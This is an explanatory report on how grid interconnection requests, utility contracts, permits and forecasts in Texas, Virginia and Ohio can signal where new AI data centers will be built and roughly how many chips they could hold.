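# Grid connection requests as early warning of new AI data centers

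## How a large electricity user gets connected, and what records the process leaves

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) in data centers, buildings full of specialized computer chips. The largest need as much electricity as a city, and most developers get it from the public grid. To do so, they file a connection request, an application to a utility or grid operator for a stated amount of power at a stated place and date. The request leads to engineering studies, contracts, transmission plans and permits, many of which exist before the first chip arrives. Researchers and governments can look in this paperwork for signs of where AI computing capacity will appear and how much there will be. States might one day also use it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. How much warning the paperwork gives depends mostly on who can see each document and when, and on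 how many of the projects get built.

The electricity industry calls a customer a "large load" if it is big enough to need its own grid study. The cut-off varies by utility but is commonly between 10 and 75 megawatts (MW). In much of the United States, two organizations share the work of connecting a large load. The local utility deals with the customer, while a grid operator, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic states or ERCOT in Texas, runs the region's high-voltage network. Elsewhere, a single vertically integrated utility generates, transmits and sells the power, and does most of the planning itself.

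Thomas and Matevosyan (2026) reviewed current American practice in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, written for the Large Loads Task Force of the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers. They condensed that practice into seven milestones, from first conversation to commissioning, but found a complete process in only a minority of cases. The sequence below is therefore a composite, and a given utility may skip steps or improvise.

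### One connection, from inquiry to full load

Suppose a developer wants 200 MW for a data center in a grid operator's region. The developer first talks to the local utility about possible sites, dates and the capacity left on nearby lines. The utility keeps the correspondence and perhaps an intake form, which outsiders do not normally see. The developer may well be making the same inquiry elsewhere. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who file in several areas to find out where they can build soonest, so even a genuine project can produce requests that lapse.

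The formal request is the first document with firm numbers. It gives the load's size, location, electrical design and growth rate. Ameren, a Midwestern utility, also asks for a ten-year forecast, according to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025). This would be the best of the documents for early warning, but it is also the one that the customer and utility tend to cover with a non-disclosure agreement. Thomas and Matevosyan found that even grid operators often know little or nothing about a particular customer until the utility passes on the details much later in the process.

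Utilities increasingly want a deposit and proof of site control with the application, mainly to weed out speculative requests. Site control means the developer owns the land, leases it or holds an option on it. The utility keeps these documents, and a lease or option may never become public, but a purchase normally puts a deed in the county's public land records. That deed may be the earliest public trace of the project, although readers may not recognize the buyer's name.

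Engineers then screen the request quickly for obvious obstacles. Next, in the system impact study, they simulate the grid with the new load attached and look for overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits and instability after a fault. The study lists the upgrades the grid needs before it can carry the load. The grid operator may review the utility's work or make its own assessment, and New York's grid operator administers the study itself for loads above its thresholds. A facilities study follows, with the detailed design of the substation and its protective equipment. Utilities and grid operators hold both studies and do not routinely publish them when the applicant is an electricity customer.

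An outsider who obtained a study would have to treat its numbers with some care. Planners told NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, that they often receive late or incomplete information about large loads, including uncertain start dates, phased construction and changing demand. Thomas and Matevosyan note that engineers may have to repeat a study several times as a result.

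If the developer wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement, which sets out the schedule, the division of costs and the performance that the utility expects. *Large Load Growth*, a consultant's presentation (Quinlan, 2026), lists common terms for the supply of power: a minimum contract length, often 10 to 15 years, payment for power whether or not the customer takes it, collateral, and fees for leaving early. A signed contract with these terms is much better evidence than a request, because backing out costs money. State regulators publish the standard tariffs, but the parties usually keep individual contracts private or redact the commercial details before filing them with the regulator. Disputes make some agreements visible. In August, Howland (2026) reported on filings at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, that revealed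 disputes over the terms for serving planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois. Microsoft was a party to one of the disputes.

A project often becomes public when it needs a transmission upgrade, because other customers may have to share the cost, new lines cross other people's land, and planners must start early, since a line takes far longer to build than a data center. In PJM's region, utilities present these upgrades at planning meetings, and PJM posts the slides online. For example, the utility Dominion Energy proposed a substation called Lost City in Henrico County, Virginia, for a data center of more than 100 MW. Dominion presented the need at a meeting in May 2023 and its proposed solution in January 2024 (PJM, 2024).

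Each project has a number, so readers can follow it for years. A Dominion substation called Atlas, with a need number from 2023, appeared again in August 2026 in slides from PJM (2026). The slides also give details about the customer without identifying it. For a planned substation called Amethyst, PJM (2025) gives the county (Chesterfield), the expected capacity (300 MW) and the requested date (October 1, 2031), but the statement of need describes the customer only as "a data center". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has used PJM's planning documents to compile tables of data-center connections that list each project's megawatts and cost. A major new line usually also needs a state regulator's approval, and that process opens a public docket with maps and testimony.

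The local authority decides on zoning and issues building permits for substation construction. These decisions and permits are normally public, even where the utility's construction schedule is not.

Energization, when the utility switches the connection on, happens in stages. Southern Company, a vertically integrated utility, treats substation readiness, first energization, testing, and full readiness as separate milestones. ERCOT requires a commissioning plan before a large load starts up. The utility and grid operator keep these records. The public usually has only the in-service date in a planning slide, which is the date the customer requested.

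A data center does not draw its full power on the first day. For Allen Creek, a proposed substation for a data center in Mecklenburg County, Virginia, slides from PJM (2023) list an initial winter load of 12 MW and a projected winter load of 110 MW for 2028. Quinlan describes two plausible outcomes for an 800 MW request: a seven-year ramp to 50 percent utilization (400 MW) or a five-year ramp to 70 percent (560 MW). The utility's meter records actual consumption, but utilities do not usually publish a single customer's consumption.

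### Power plants wait in a public queue

A queue is the list of requests that the utility or grid operator has neither connected nor removed. For power plants, it is public and detailed. FERC's Order 2003 created standard national procedures for connecting large generators, and FERC's *Large Generator Interconnection Procedures* (2020) include a section on posting requests to OASIS, the public website that a transmission provider must run. The provider must list every request with its megawatts, county and state, connection point, in-service date, queue position, available studies, date of application and type of plant, according to typical tariff wording reproduced in *OASIS Posting*, from the clause library Law Insider. Under some versions, including one in Law Insider's *OASIS Posting Sample Clauses*, the provider withholds the applicant's name until the applicant signs an agreement.

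Someone looking for early warning of new power plants can find most of it online. El Paso Electric, for example, lists a 150 MW solar and battery project in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The entry includes the application date in September 2017, the substation the project will join and the studies that engineers have completed. ISO New England, that region's grid operator, lets visitors filter its queue by state and fuel. Interconnection.fyi, a free tracker, gathers such lists from grid operators and utilities and updates them daily.

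No comparable register is standard for customers, largely because of jurisdiction. In a letter urging FERC to act, the Department of Energy (2025) noted that the commission had historically not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections. Utilities handled them under state or federal tariffs, and there was little need for a list while big requests were rare. Powell and colleagues report that utilities have tended to evaluate large loads one at a time, and that in many cases little information is available about which projects are in the queue or about their owners, locations, sizes and progress. Regulators can also find the process opaque. Virginia Business reported that in November 2025 state regulators directed Dominion to explain how its large-load queue works.

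When a grid operator publishes information about customers' requests, it may give only a total, which can reveal a surge in requests but can't identify individual buildings. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status* (2022), for example, reported 37,323 MW of projects for October 2022, after staff removed one duplicate.

When a developer pairs a data center with a power plant that will connect to the grid, the grid operator may study the pair under its generator procedures. The plant can then appear in the public queue even if the data center does not. Under pressure from federal orders of June 2026, PJM also proposed in November to study large loads and power plants in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The law firm Linklaters notes that the orders impose no requirements on utilities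 outside the regional grid operators' territory. Studying customers alongside generators would not by itself put the customers on a public list.

### Air permits, building permits and tax deals

A data center also leaves records with authorities outside the electricity system, and these are often easier to obtain. Air permits are probably the most useful. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because the generators pollute, the developer normally needs a permit from the air-quality regulator that lists the number of generators and the size of each. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its database of AI data centers, treats the generators' combined capacity as a guide to the site's peak demand. The guide is imperfect because some sites, increasingly including the largest AI data centers, install far less backup than they would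 need to run at full power. The permit application may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner. Gas turbines need an air permit too, so a developer that generates its own power also leaves this record.

Water and building permits can be nearly as informative. A permit document for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, lists the nominal flow through one building's cooling towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. That flow corresponds to about 212 MW of cooling capacity under standard engineering conversions, close to the 210.5 MW that Epoch AI had independently estimated from the number and size of the fans in an overhead image. Local governments also often offer data centers tax reductions, and the resulting contracts can describe the project, as the one for developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center does.

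All of these records describe plans, and projects can fall behind schedule or change size after the permit is issued. Local governments also differ in what they put online, and the differences are even larger outside the United States. Epoch AI therefore checks permits against satellite images and company statements wherever it can.

### From megawatts to chips

Megawatts matter here because they limit the number of chips that a site can run. The usual unit of AI computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip, and that figure already includes the processors, memory and networking inside the server. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment in the building, which gives the "IT power". It then multiplies by a facility factor for cooling,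 electrical losses and lighting at peak: 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence for the site. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s the sum runs as follows:

- Servers: 100,000 × 1.275 kW = 127.5 MW
- IT power: 127.5 MW × 1.14 ≈ 145 MW
- Whole facility: 145 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 174 to 203 MW

The developer requesting 200 MW could thus be planning for roughly 100,000 H100s. That much power would supply between 98,000 and 115,000 of them, depending on the facility factor.

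Indications of a real site's power capacity can differ. For the data center in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very large cluster from a modest one, but not to enforce a precise limit.

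Chips also change faster than connections do. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system packs 72 chips into a rack. According to the company's specifications, each chip performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and draws about 1.2 kW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 for this system to cover the servers and other computing equipment. The 145 MW of IT power that ran 100,000 H100s would therefore run about 70,000 of the newer chips, equivalent to about 175,000 H100s. The connection request would be the same in both cases. For a project like Amethyst, with a requested date in 2031, nobody can yet know which chips will be installed, so the H100 figure is best read as a lower bound on the site's computing capacity if it were filled with AI hardware.

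A connection request states the most power a customer may draw, but not what the customer will use it for. Even a planning slide that mentions a data center does not show whether the building will train AI models or host websites. Quinlan points out that one meter often covers different types of load, especially where several tenants share a site, and that many data centers serve banks, hospitals and airlines. The tenant may be unclear even after the building is running, because AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud providers, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any particular data center is often secret.

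## Texas: a public count of requests that far exceeds what gets built

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has published the total of large-load requests since 2022, counting sites of 75 megawatts (MW) or more. The total was about 37 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW each) in October 2022. It was 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By March 26, 2026, it was about 410 GW, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by ERCOT's chief executive. ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW by mid-year (ERCOT, 2026). The June total was about 474 GW, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to a second *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026).

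ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. The June total of requests is five and a half times that. Latitude Media reports that ERCOT's region added only about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, so the grid could hardly serve most of these requests by the dates developers want, and ERCOT does not expect it to. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, mostly because of large loads, but The Texas Tribune reports that ERCOT itself considers such forecasts wrong.

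The total also moves in jumps. The rise to 410 GW came from many requests submitted by one utility, Oncor, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). Two weeks earlier, ERCOT had disclosed that it was still processing 137 new submissions totaling about 140 GW by 2036, presumably including many of Oncor's. A jump like this shows when ERCOT logged the requests, which may be months after developers made their plans.

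ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, breaks down the requests as a group by size, project type, zone, utility, filing date, in-service date and stage of approval. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) draws on an earlier edition to report that data centers made up 72.9 percent of the December 2025 total and cryptocurrency mines 8.8 percent. But the slides don't name customers or sites, and the breakdown by utility merges categories with fewer than five customers to protect their data. ERCOT is building an online portal where customers can look up their own projects. Outsiders can learn that 80 of the requests exceeded 1 GW in late 2025, but not where those projects are.

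### Approved load and running load

The March slides also contain the best public evidence on false alarms. By then ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW of large load to energize, and it observed 3,883 MW in use, the sum of each site's highest demand during the month. (The slide dates this reading to March 2025, almost certainly a mistake for 2026.) The sites' highest combined demand at any one moment was slightly lower, at 3,801 MW.

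So about 43 percent of the approved load was running. This is a low estimate of how much had been built, because a new data center takes years to reach full power and a finished site may use less power in some months. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's April figures as 5.9 GW observed energized and 3.2 GW approved but not operating, which would put the running share at 65 percent. The shares probably differ because ERCOT bases its "observed energized" figure on the highest demand each site has ever reached, not the highest in one month.

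The queue is far larger than these figures. If AI chips filled all the data centers in the June total, the conversion in the previous section would give 210 to 245 million H100s. The same conversion gives about 2 million for the load observed running in March, and that is an overestimate because the load includes cryptocurrency mines and factories.

Running load equals 0.9 percent of the queue, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides. That figure correctly describes the queue at one moment, but it badly understates the share of requests that developers eventually complete, because the running sites mostly come from old requests and the queue consists mostly of new ones. The queue grew by 411 GW between the end of 2024 and June 2026, so at least 87 percent of the June total entered the count in those 18 months.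 Most of these projects are not due yet. In Henry's *Large Load Update*, a note from the chief engineer of the state's grid reliability body, most of the requested start dates as of October 2025 fell before the middle of 2028, and the latest fell at the end of 2031.

Growth in requests can by itself make the ratio of running to requested capacity very small. Suppose developers request 10 GW in the first year, double their annual requests every year after that, and finish every project four years after filing. By the end of the fifth year they have requested 310 GW (10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160), but only the first 10 GW is running, or about 3 percent.

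### What a cohort calculation would need

A fairer method is to group requests by the year of filing and follow each group, or cohort, over time. For the requests filed in a given year, the completion rate after *t* years is:

completion rate = MW running *t* years after filing ÷ MW originally requested

To work this out, an analyst would need a permanent identifier for every request, with its filing date, original size and start date, any later changes, the date of withdrawal or energization, and the highest demand observed since. Withdrawn requests have to stay in the denominator, or the share that gets built will look too high. Pending requests should count as unresolved, not as failures, so the 2025 and 2026 cohorts provide very little evidence for now. The analyst would also need to know which requests belong to the same project.

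ERCOT probably holds much of this information. It set up an interim process for tracking large loads in 2022, and the state's Public Utility Commission approved a permanent version in May 2025, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). But the public slides chart filing dates and in-service dates separately, so a reader cannot match the two. They can also split one project between categories, because when ERCOT approves only part of a request, it moves the remaining megawatts back to "No Studies Submitted".

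The published totals imply that by March 2026 ERCOT had approved at most roughly 24 percent of the megawatts on its October 2022 list, the oldest cohort, after about three and a half years. This limit assumes that every approved megawatt was already on that list, which is unlikely. By the same reasoning, no more than about 16 percent was running by April. Developers may still build some of the rest. Many of the early requests also came from cryptocurrency miners, so the rate for AI data centers could differ considerably. The upper limit is far above 0.9 percent, but low enough to suggest that most requests do not become running load within a few years.

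### Why one project can produce several requests

Until recently, a company only had to fill out an information form to get in line for a grid connection, the Texas Tribune reports. A place in line could be valuable because power had become hard to get, and a site with a prospect of power is easier to sell or lease. Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, told the Tribune that speculators were joining the queue without doing the work needed to finance and build a data center. ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025, under a system designed for a queue of 40 to 50 projects.

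Serious developers also had reason to file more than once, both to find out where they could build soonest and because ERCOT's old process made it risky to rely on a single request. Engineers studied projects one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of others nearby, so a developer close to approval could have to wait for a restudy. Several developers may also compete for the same tenant, each with its own site and request.

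If a company needs 500 MW and files for it in four places, the queue grows by 2,000 MW. If the company then builds one data center and drops the other three requests, only a quarter of the requested load appears, even though the project went ahead. The dropped requests were wrong about the location, but they were still correct evidence that a 500 MW data center was coming. A purely speculative request has no such project behind it.

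Nobody has published a reliable split between the two kinds, and Boms said ERCOT does not know exactly how many requests will never lead to construction. Even the utilities may be unable to spot duplicates, particularly when developers file through front companies.

### Senate Bill 6: fees, site control and disclosure

The Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to make weak requests more expensive. The law requires the Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for loads of 75 MW and above. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, provide financial security, and disclose whether they are pursuing a substantially similar request. They must also contribute to the utility's costs of connecting them, as ERCOT's *89th Legislative Session* (2026) sets out.

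In March 2026 the commission proposed a rule that would require larger payments from developers. Under an intermediate agreement, a developer would post a deposit of $50,000 per MW, of which only 20 percent would be refundable. When the developer signed the final interconnection agreement, the full deposit would become a non-refundable fee, and the developer would also have to pay toward the equipment the utility builds to serve it. The deposit would be $10 million for the 200 MW data center in the previous section and almost $24 billion for the whole June queue.

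Sums like these should deter companies that have only filled in a form. They are less likely to stop a rich developer from keeping several options open, because the deposit on a 1 GW data center would be $50 million, while the data center and its AI chips would cost tens of billions. The disclosure requirement probably matters more to such a developer, but it depends on honest answers, which go to the utility and ERCOT, not to the public.

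The commission has also changed the forecast rules so that, after 2026, ERCOT may include a large load only if the customer has signed an interconnection agreement that meets the new standards. The forecast could then become a better public guide to future load than the queue.

### Batch Zero

ERCOT is responding to the repeated restudies by studying projects together, starting with a group called "Batch Zero". ERCOT adopted the rules on June 2, 2026, and the commission approved them on June 18. Projects that are far enough along enter as "base load", which preserves the capacity that earlier studies gave them. Others enter as "studied load". ERCOT will calculate how much power the grid can supply to each studied-load project in each year from 2028 to 2032. A project may get all the power it requested, part of it, or none until a later batch.

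To qualify, a project needed an existing engineering study and a dynamic model, which is a computer model of how the load will behave on the grid. Developers had until July 10 to submit the model. Vegas gave senators a preliminary breakdown as of July 28:

| Status in Batch Zero | Requests | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
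| Not included: no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Not included: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The first test therefore left out 59 percent of the requested load. ERCOT kept those requests in the queue. They can wait for the next batch, which opens in summer 2027, so the published total may stay high for a long time. The eligible projects alone came to about 205 GW, more than twice the record peak.

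That number was hard for outsiders to predict. In mid-June, *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) announced an estimate by the energy data company Enverus that Batch Zero would include 55 projects with 21.7 GW. Enverus used its own list of 197 projects, while ERCOT found 326 eligible. ERCOT may yet disqualify enough of them to bring its figure closer to the estimate, but Enverus, which sells project-level data, apparently did not know about many of the projects that had already completed a study.

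ERCOT had planned to check the paperwork of a sample of developers. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the process before any could proceed. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines for energization. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

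The evidence that the auditors want would be very useful to anyone trying to predict what gets built. ERCOT (2026), in a presentation to the commission, listed the requirements, which vary with the project's category:

- proof of site control
- orders for equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive
- contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor
- confirmation of the end customer, with a power service agreement or a binding contract as possible proof
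- financial security, confirmed by the utility
- disclosure of similar requests, progress on permits, backup generation and power purchases

Some of these needed only a sworn statement to enter Batch Zero, and the audit lets ERCOT ask for the supporting documents. ERCOT staff can also inspect certain sites where developers want power before April 2027. Developers that fail the audit or do not respond lose their place in the batch.

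By early December 2026 the process had produced no public count of verified projects. ERCOT sent utilities its conditional classifications on September 3 and is due to file its reports on December 10, a week before the commission meets. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that an ERCOT official told the commission in August that it would miss the original April 9, 2027 deadline for the study results. State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-center permits by November 18, according to Rains's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026). ERCOT planned a harder financial test for later, requiring Batch Zero developers to post security for their development and prove site control by June 2027, but the audit may delay that date too.

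### What happened when Ohio charged for certainty

Requests to AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, fell 57 percent after the state began requiring a financial commitment from large new data centers. The utility stopped signing new data-center agreements in central Ohio in 2023, and by the following year developers had inquired about some 30 GW. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved a special tariff for new data centers above 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they leave early. A few months later AEP Ohio put the remaining requests at about 13 GW.

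The 30 GW consisted of inquiries made during a moratorium and the 13 GW of requests under the new terms, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Some of the missing projects were probably real and went to another utility. Still, developers representing more than half of the earlier load would not accept a long contract to get it. The fall does not show how much of the remaining 13 GW will be built.

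Texas has not had a comparable fall. Its total kept rising while regulators were writing the new rules, from 410 GW in March to 474 GW in June, and the groups in the July breakdown add up to 498 GW. One would expect this rise if developers can stay in line without posting the larger deposits. Ohio's terms are also tougher in one respect. An Ohio customer that signs up for 200 MW has to keep paying for 170 MW even if its data center is half empty, whereas a Texas developer can limit its loss to a deposit.

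### The point at which a Texas request becomes credible

An initial request in Texas is poor evidence that a particular data center will be built. A completed study is somewhat better evidence, and much of the requested load doesn't have one. In April, 321 GW had no studies, according to Data Center Frontier. But the 205 GW with studies is still far too much to expect all of it to be built.

A request first becomes a strong signal when the developer has signed an agreement, posted security and told the utility to start building, especially if it has also ordered equipment with long delivery times. Canceling at that point costs substantial money, and the site may still be a year or more from running. Part of the base-load group in Batch Zero should meet this standard. But the group's 65 GW total can also include other projects, such as sites that are already running, because ERCOT lets several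 kinds of project qualify as base load.

Later on, a project must pass ERCOT's quarterly stability assessment, which tests whether the grid stays stable as new loads come online. ERCOT expected six large loads totaling 1,959 MW in the assessment with an August 1 deadline and projected that they would energize in the first quarter of 2027, which gives five to eight months' notice. By August, another 17 loads, with a combined peak of 6,608 MW after a five-year ramp, needed only final approval to energize. These projects are very likely real, but the governor's pause held them up at this last step, so even a nearly finished connection does not give a dependable start date.

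Anyone reading ERCOT's slides in August could thus have expected about 2 GW of new large load early in 2027, subject to the audit. The slides did not show who would use the power or where.

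## Virginia and the mid-Atlantic grid: the filings that showed the 2023–2025 data-center boom

Virginia has the largest data-center market in the world, and its biggest utility, Dominion Energy, has metered that market since 2013. Readers can now compare the forecasts and contract totals Dominion published in 2023 with the load that followed, but they can't yet do this for most of the Texas queue.

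Peak demand from Dominion's data centers rose from 2,767 MW in 2022 to about 4,000 MW in 2025, roughly the same pace of growth as before. Contracted capacity grew much faster, from about 16 GW in August 2023 to 47 GW in July 2025. The filings from those years mostly recorded a boom in plans, and the load from most of them was not due until later.

### Two forecasts from 2023

An outsider could have read about the growth in June 2023 in a presentation on PJM's website. Dominion Energy (2023) reported there that data centers already accounted for 21 percent of its electricity sales, and forecast nearly 5,000 MW of demand by 2027. By October, PJM had also posted Dominion Energy's *2023 15-Year Data Center Plan* (2023), with a higher forecast from August. The table compares both forecasts with actual demand, in MW.

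| Year | June 2023 forecast | August 2023 forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,127 | 3,375 | 3,183 |
| 2024 | 3,627 | 4,066 | 3,514 |
| 2025 | 3,888 | 4,296 | about 4,000 |

*Data Center Forecasting*, a later Dominion presentation, gives the actual figures for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figure is the highest combined demand at one moment, so it may be slightly low compared with the others, which Dominion based on customers' bills. The June forecast was within about 3 percent of the actual figure every year. The August forecast was too high every year, by 16 percent in 2024.

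Dominion forecasts demand by modeling each of its largest customers individually from years of meter readings, then checking the result against signed contracts. It advises other utilities to forecast metered load rather than requested capacity, because customers request more capacity than they use.

Over two or three years, extending the 2022 trend would have predicted demand nearly as well as knowing about the contracts. Demand rose by 465 MW in 2022. Adding 465 MW for each later year gives 3,232, 3,697 and 4,162 MW, all within about 5 percent of the actual figures.

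The filings were more useful on location. Loudoun County had 74 percent of the market in 2023, but Dominion predicted in its October presentation that growth would move farther south, to Prince William County, the Stafford area, Henrico County and the Southside region, where developers were working on nine properties with 1.5 to 2 GW. Individual requests soon appeared in some of these places. Dominion presented the need for Allen Creek, the Mecklenburg County substation described earlier, on October 31, 2023, and the solution on July 9, 2024, according to its *Dominion Local Plan* (2025). In October 2025, *Dominion Supplemental Projects* (2025) added a 300 MW data center in Caroline County, also well south of Loudoun.

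### Dominion's three contracts

Dominion signs three contracts in sequence with a data-center customer. Blackwell (2026), who directs the utility's data-center practice, explained them in a letter to PJM.

The first is an engineering letter of authorization. The customer must control the site, submit an engineered site plan and pay a $250,000 deposit. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the project needs, what it will cost and when power could arrive. The customer can withdraw afterwards. For a 300 MW project, the deposit is about $830 per MW, compared with the $50,000 per MW that Texas regulators proposed for an intermediate agreement.

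The second contract is a construction letter of authorization. The customer has 90 days after the engineering work to request it and another 90 days to sign, or Dominion cancels the project. A customer that signs must put down deposits on equipment with long delivery times, agree to sign the third contract later, and repay Dominion's spending if the customer cancels before energization. In return, Dominion reserves capacity on its system and counts the load as firm. Dominion typically energizes the project three years after ordering the equipment.

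The third contract, the electric service agreement, sets the contracted capacity and the collateral. Dominion will not install a meter without it. It is the best evidence that a site will draw power, but the customer signs it only after the infrastructure is complete. The construction letter is probably more useful for early warning because it commits a substantial sum about three years ahead.

Dominion reports the totals on its earnings calls. In GW:

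| Date | Engineering | Construction | Service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 16.5 |
| July 2024 | 8 | | 8 | |
| December 2024 | 26 | 5 | 9 | 40 |
| July 2025 | 30.1 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 47 |
| December 2025 | | | | over 48 |
| October 2026 | | | over 12 | 54.9 |

The 2024 figures are from DatacenterDynamics' *Dominion Energy nearly doubles data center capacity under contract to 40GW*, and the December 2025 total is from Oladimeji (2026), *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity*. The latest figures are from the October 30 earnings call, which DiGangi (2026) reported in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*.

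The engineering total more than tripled in the second half of 2024, while service agreements grew by about 1 GW. On Blackwell's timetable, a project that entered engineering in late 2024 would get power in late 2028 or 2029, so 2025 load can't show whether the surge was real.

Many of the 2023 projects may have gone ahead, which would be a far better record than Texas's early requests seem to have. Between August 2023 and July 2025, the combined total for construction and service rose by 9.1 GW, slightly more than the total in engineering at the start. But Dominion does not publish what happened to each project, and some of the increase could have come from newer ones.

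Even a service agreement overstates the load. In July 2025 Dominion had 9.8 GW under service agreements, more than twice data centers' peak demand that year. Customers ask for spare capacity and take years to fill their buildings. Dominion connected 15 data centers with 933 MW of capacity in 2023, according to Bisnow's *Dominion Energy Will Connect 15 New Data Centers In Virginia This Year* (2024), but demand rose by only 416 MW. Blackwell's letter forecasts 16.6 GW of demand by 2046, about a third of the 47 GW then under contract. An estimate of chip numbers based on contracted capacity would be several times too high.

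### PJM's forecasts, revised every January

PJM publishes a long-term forecast of peak demand each January. Utilities can ask PJM to add new loads that its model would otherwise miss. These "large load adjustments" now largely determine how fast the forecast grows, and they give outsiders an indirect view of the utilities' private contracts.

In 2021 PJM expected summer peak demand to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. The forecast was 0.4 percent in 2023, 1.7 percent in January 2024, 3.1 percent in January 2025, and 3.6 percent in January 2026. Howland's *PJM Triples Annual Load Growth Forecast to 2.4%* listed Dominion's zone among the fastest-growing in the January 2024 forecast (the 2.4 percent in the title refers to total electricity use).

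The size of the boom became obvious in these regional totals only in January 2024. PJM covers 13 states, so rapid growth in a few Virginia counties had little effect on the average. An analyst could have seen the boom half a year earlier in Dominion's June 2023 presentation.

In an accuracy report, PJM (2026) compared its January 2025 forecast with actual loads. In the four zones for which it published readings, large loads reached about 8,170 MW in July 2025, 8 percent more than the forecast of about 7,570 MW. Most of the difference was in Dominion's zone, where the reading was 5,563 MW and the forecast 4,970 MW. This tested the forecast only six months ahead, and most of the data centers in PJM's longer-range forecasts did not yet exist.

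The zone's total also exceeds the roughly 4,000 MW that Dominion reported for its own customers, because the zone includes data centers served by electric cooperatives, which are member-owned utilities such as NOVEC in northern Virginia. Someone who followed only Dominion's earnings calls would have missed more than a quarter of the load.

PJM vetted the utilities' adjustments more strictly for its 2026 forecast. PJM (2026) told its members that it labeled projects with a service or construction commitment "firm" and let only those affect its capacity auctions, in which it buys generating capacity in advance. It assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of its requested capacity, unless the utility could justify another figure. Under these assumptions, a 300 MW request would add 210 MW after at least three years. PJM discounted non-firm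 projects further because they were less certain, according to its *Load Forecast Report* (2026).

The stricter checks helped reduce the forecast for summer 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6 percent, and the 2026 forecast by 2,564 MW, according to POWER Magazine. PJM also updated its assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy, so these cuts do not measure how many requests were false. Its long-term forecast did not fall. In January 2025, PJM expected demand to reach 220 GW in 15 years, and a year later it expected 222 GW by 2036.

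### The national forecasts

Utilities and grid operators across the country also file demand forecasts with FERC every year on the public Form 714. The consulting firm Grid Strategies added them up in *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over* (December 2023) and found that planners had raised their five-year forecast of growth in national peak demand from 23 GW to 38 GW in one year. Grid Strategies put the five-year figure at 128 GW in December 2024, including updates that planners had announced since filing, and at 166 GW in November 2025.

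The first of those five-year periods ends in 2028, so nobody can check the forecasts yet. Grid Strategies itself thought the 2025 figure was too high. Utilities' forecasts implied about 90 GW of data-center growth by 2030, while market analysts' estimates were closer to 65 GW. A national total can also include duplicate requests for the same project.

By the end of 2023, an outsider could have known that American utilities expected electricity demand to rise sharply, and that data centers in Virginia were already causing a sharp rise there. The national forecast more than quadrupled over the next two years, which shows that the size of the increase was still very uncertain.

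### AI use and the customers' names

None of these filings could show how much of the load was for AI. Dominion's October 2023 presentation listed AI as one reason for growth, along with cloud computing, smartphones and 5G. The June presentation grouped customers into cloud companies, landlords that lease space, businesses with their own data centers, fiber hubs and cryptocurrency miners, with no category for AI.

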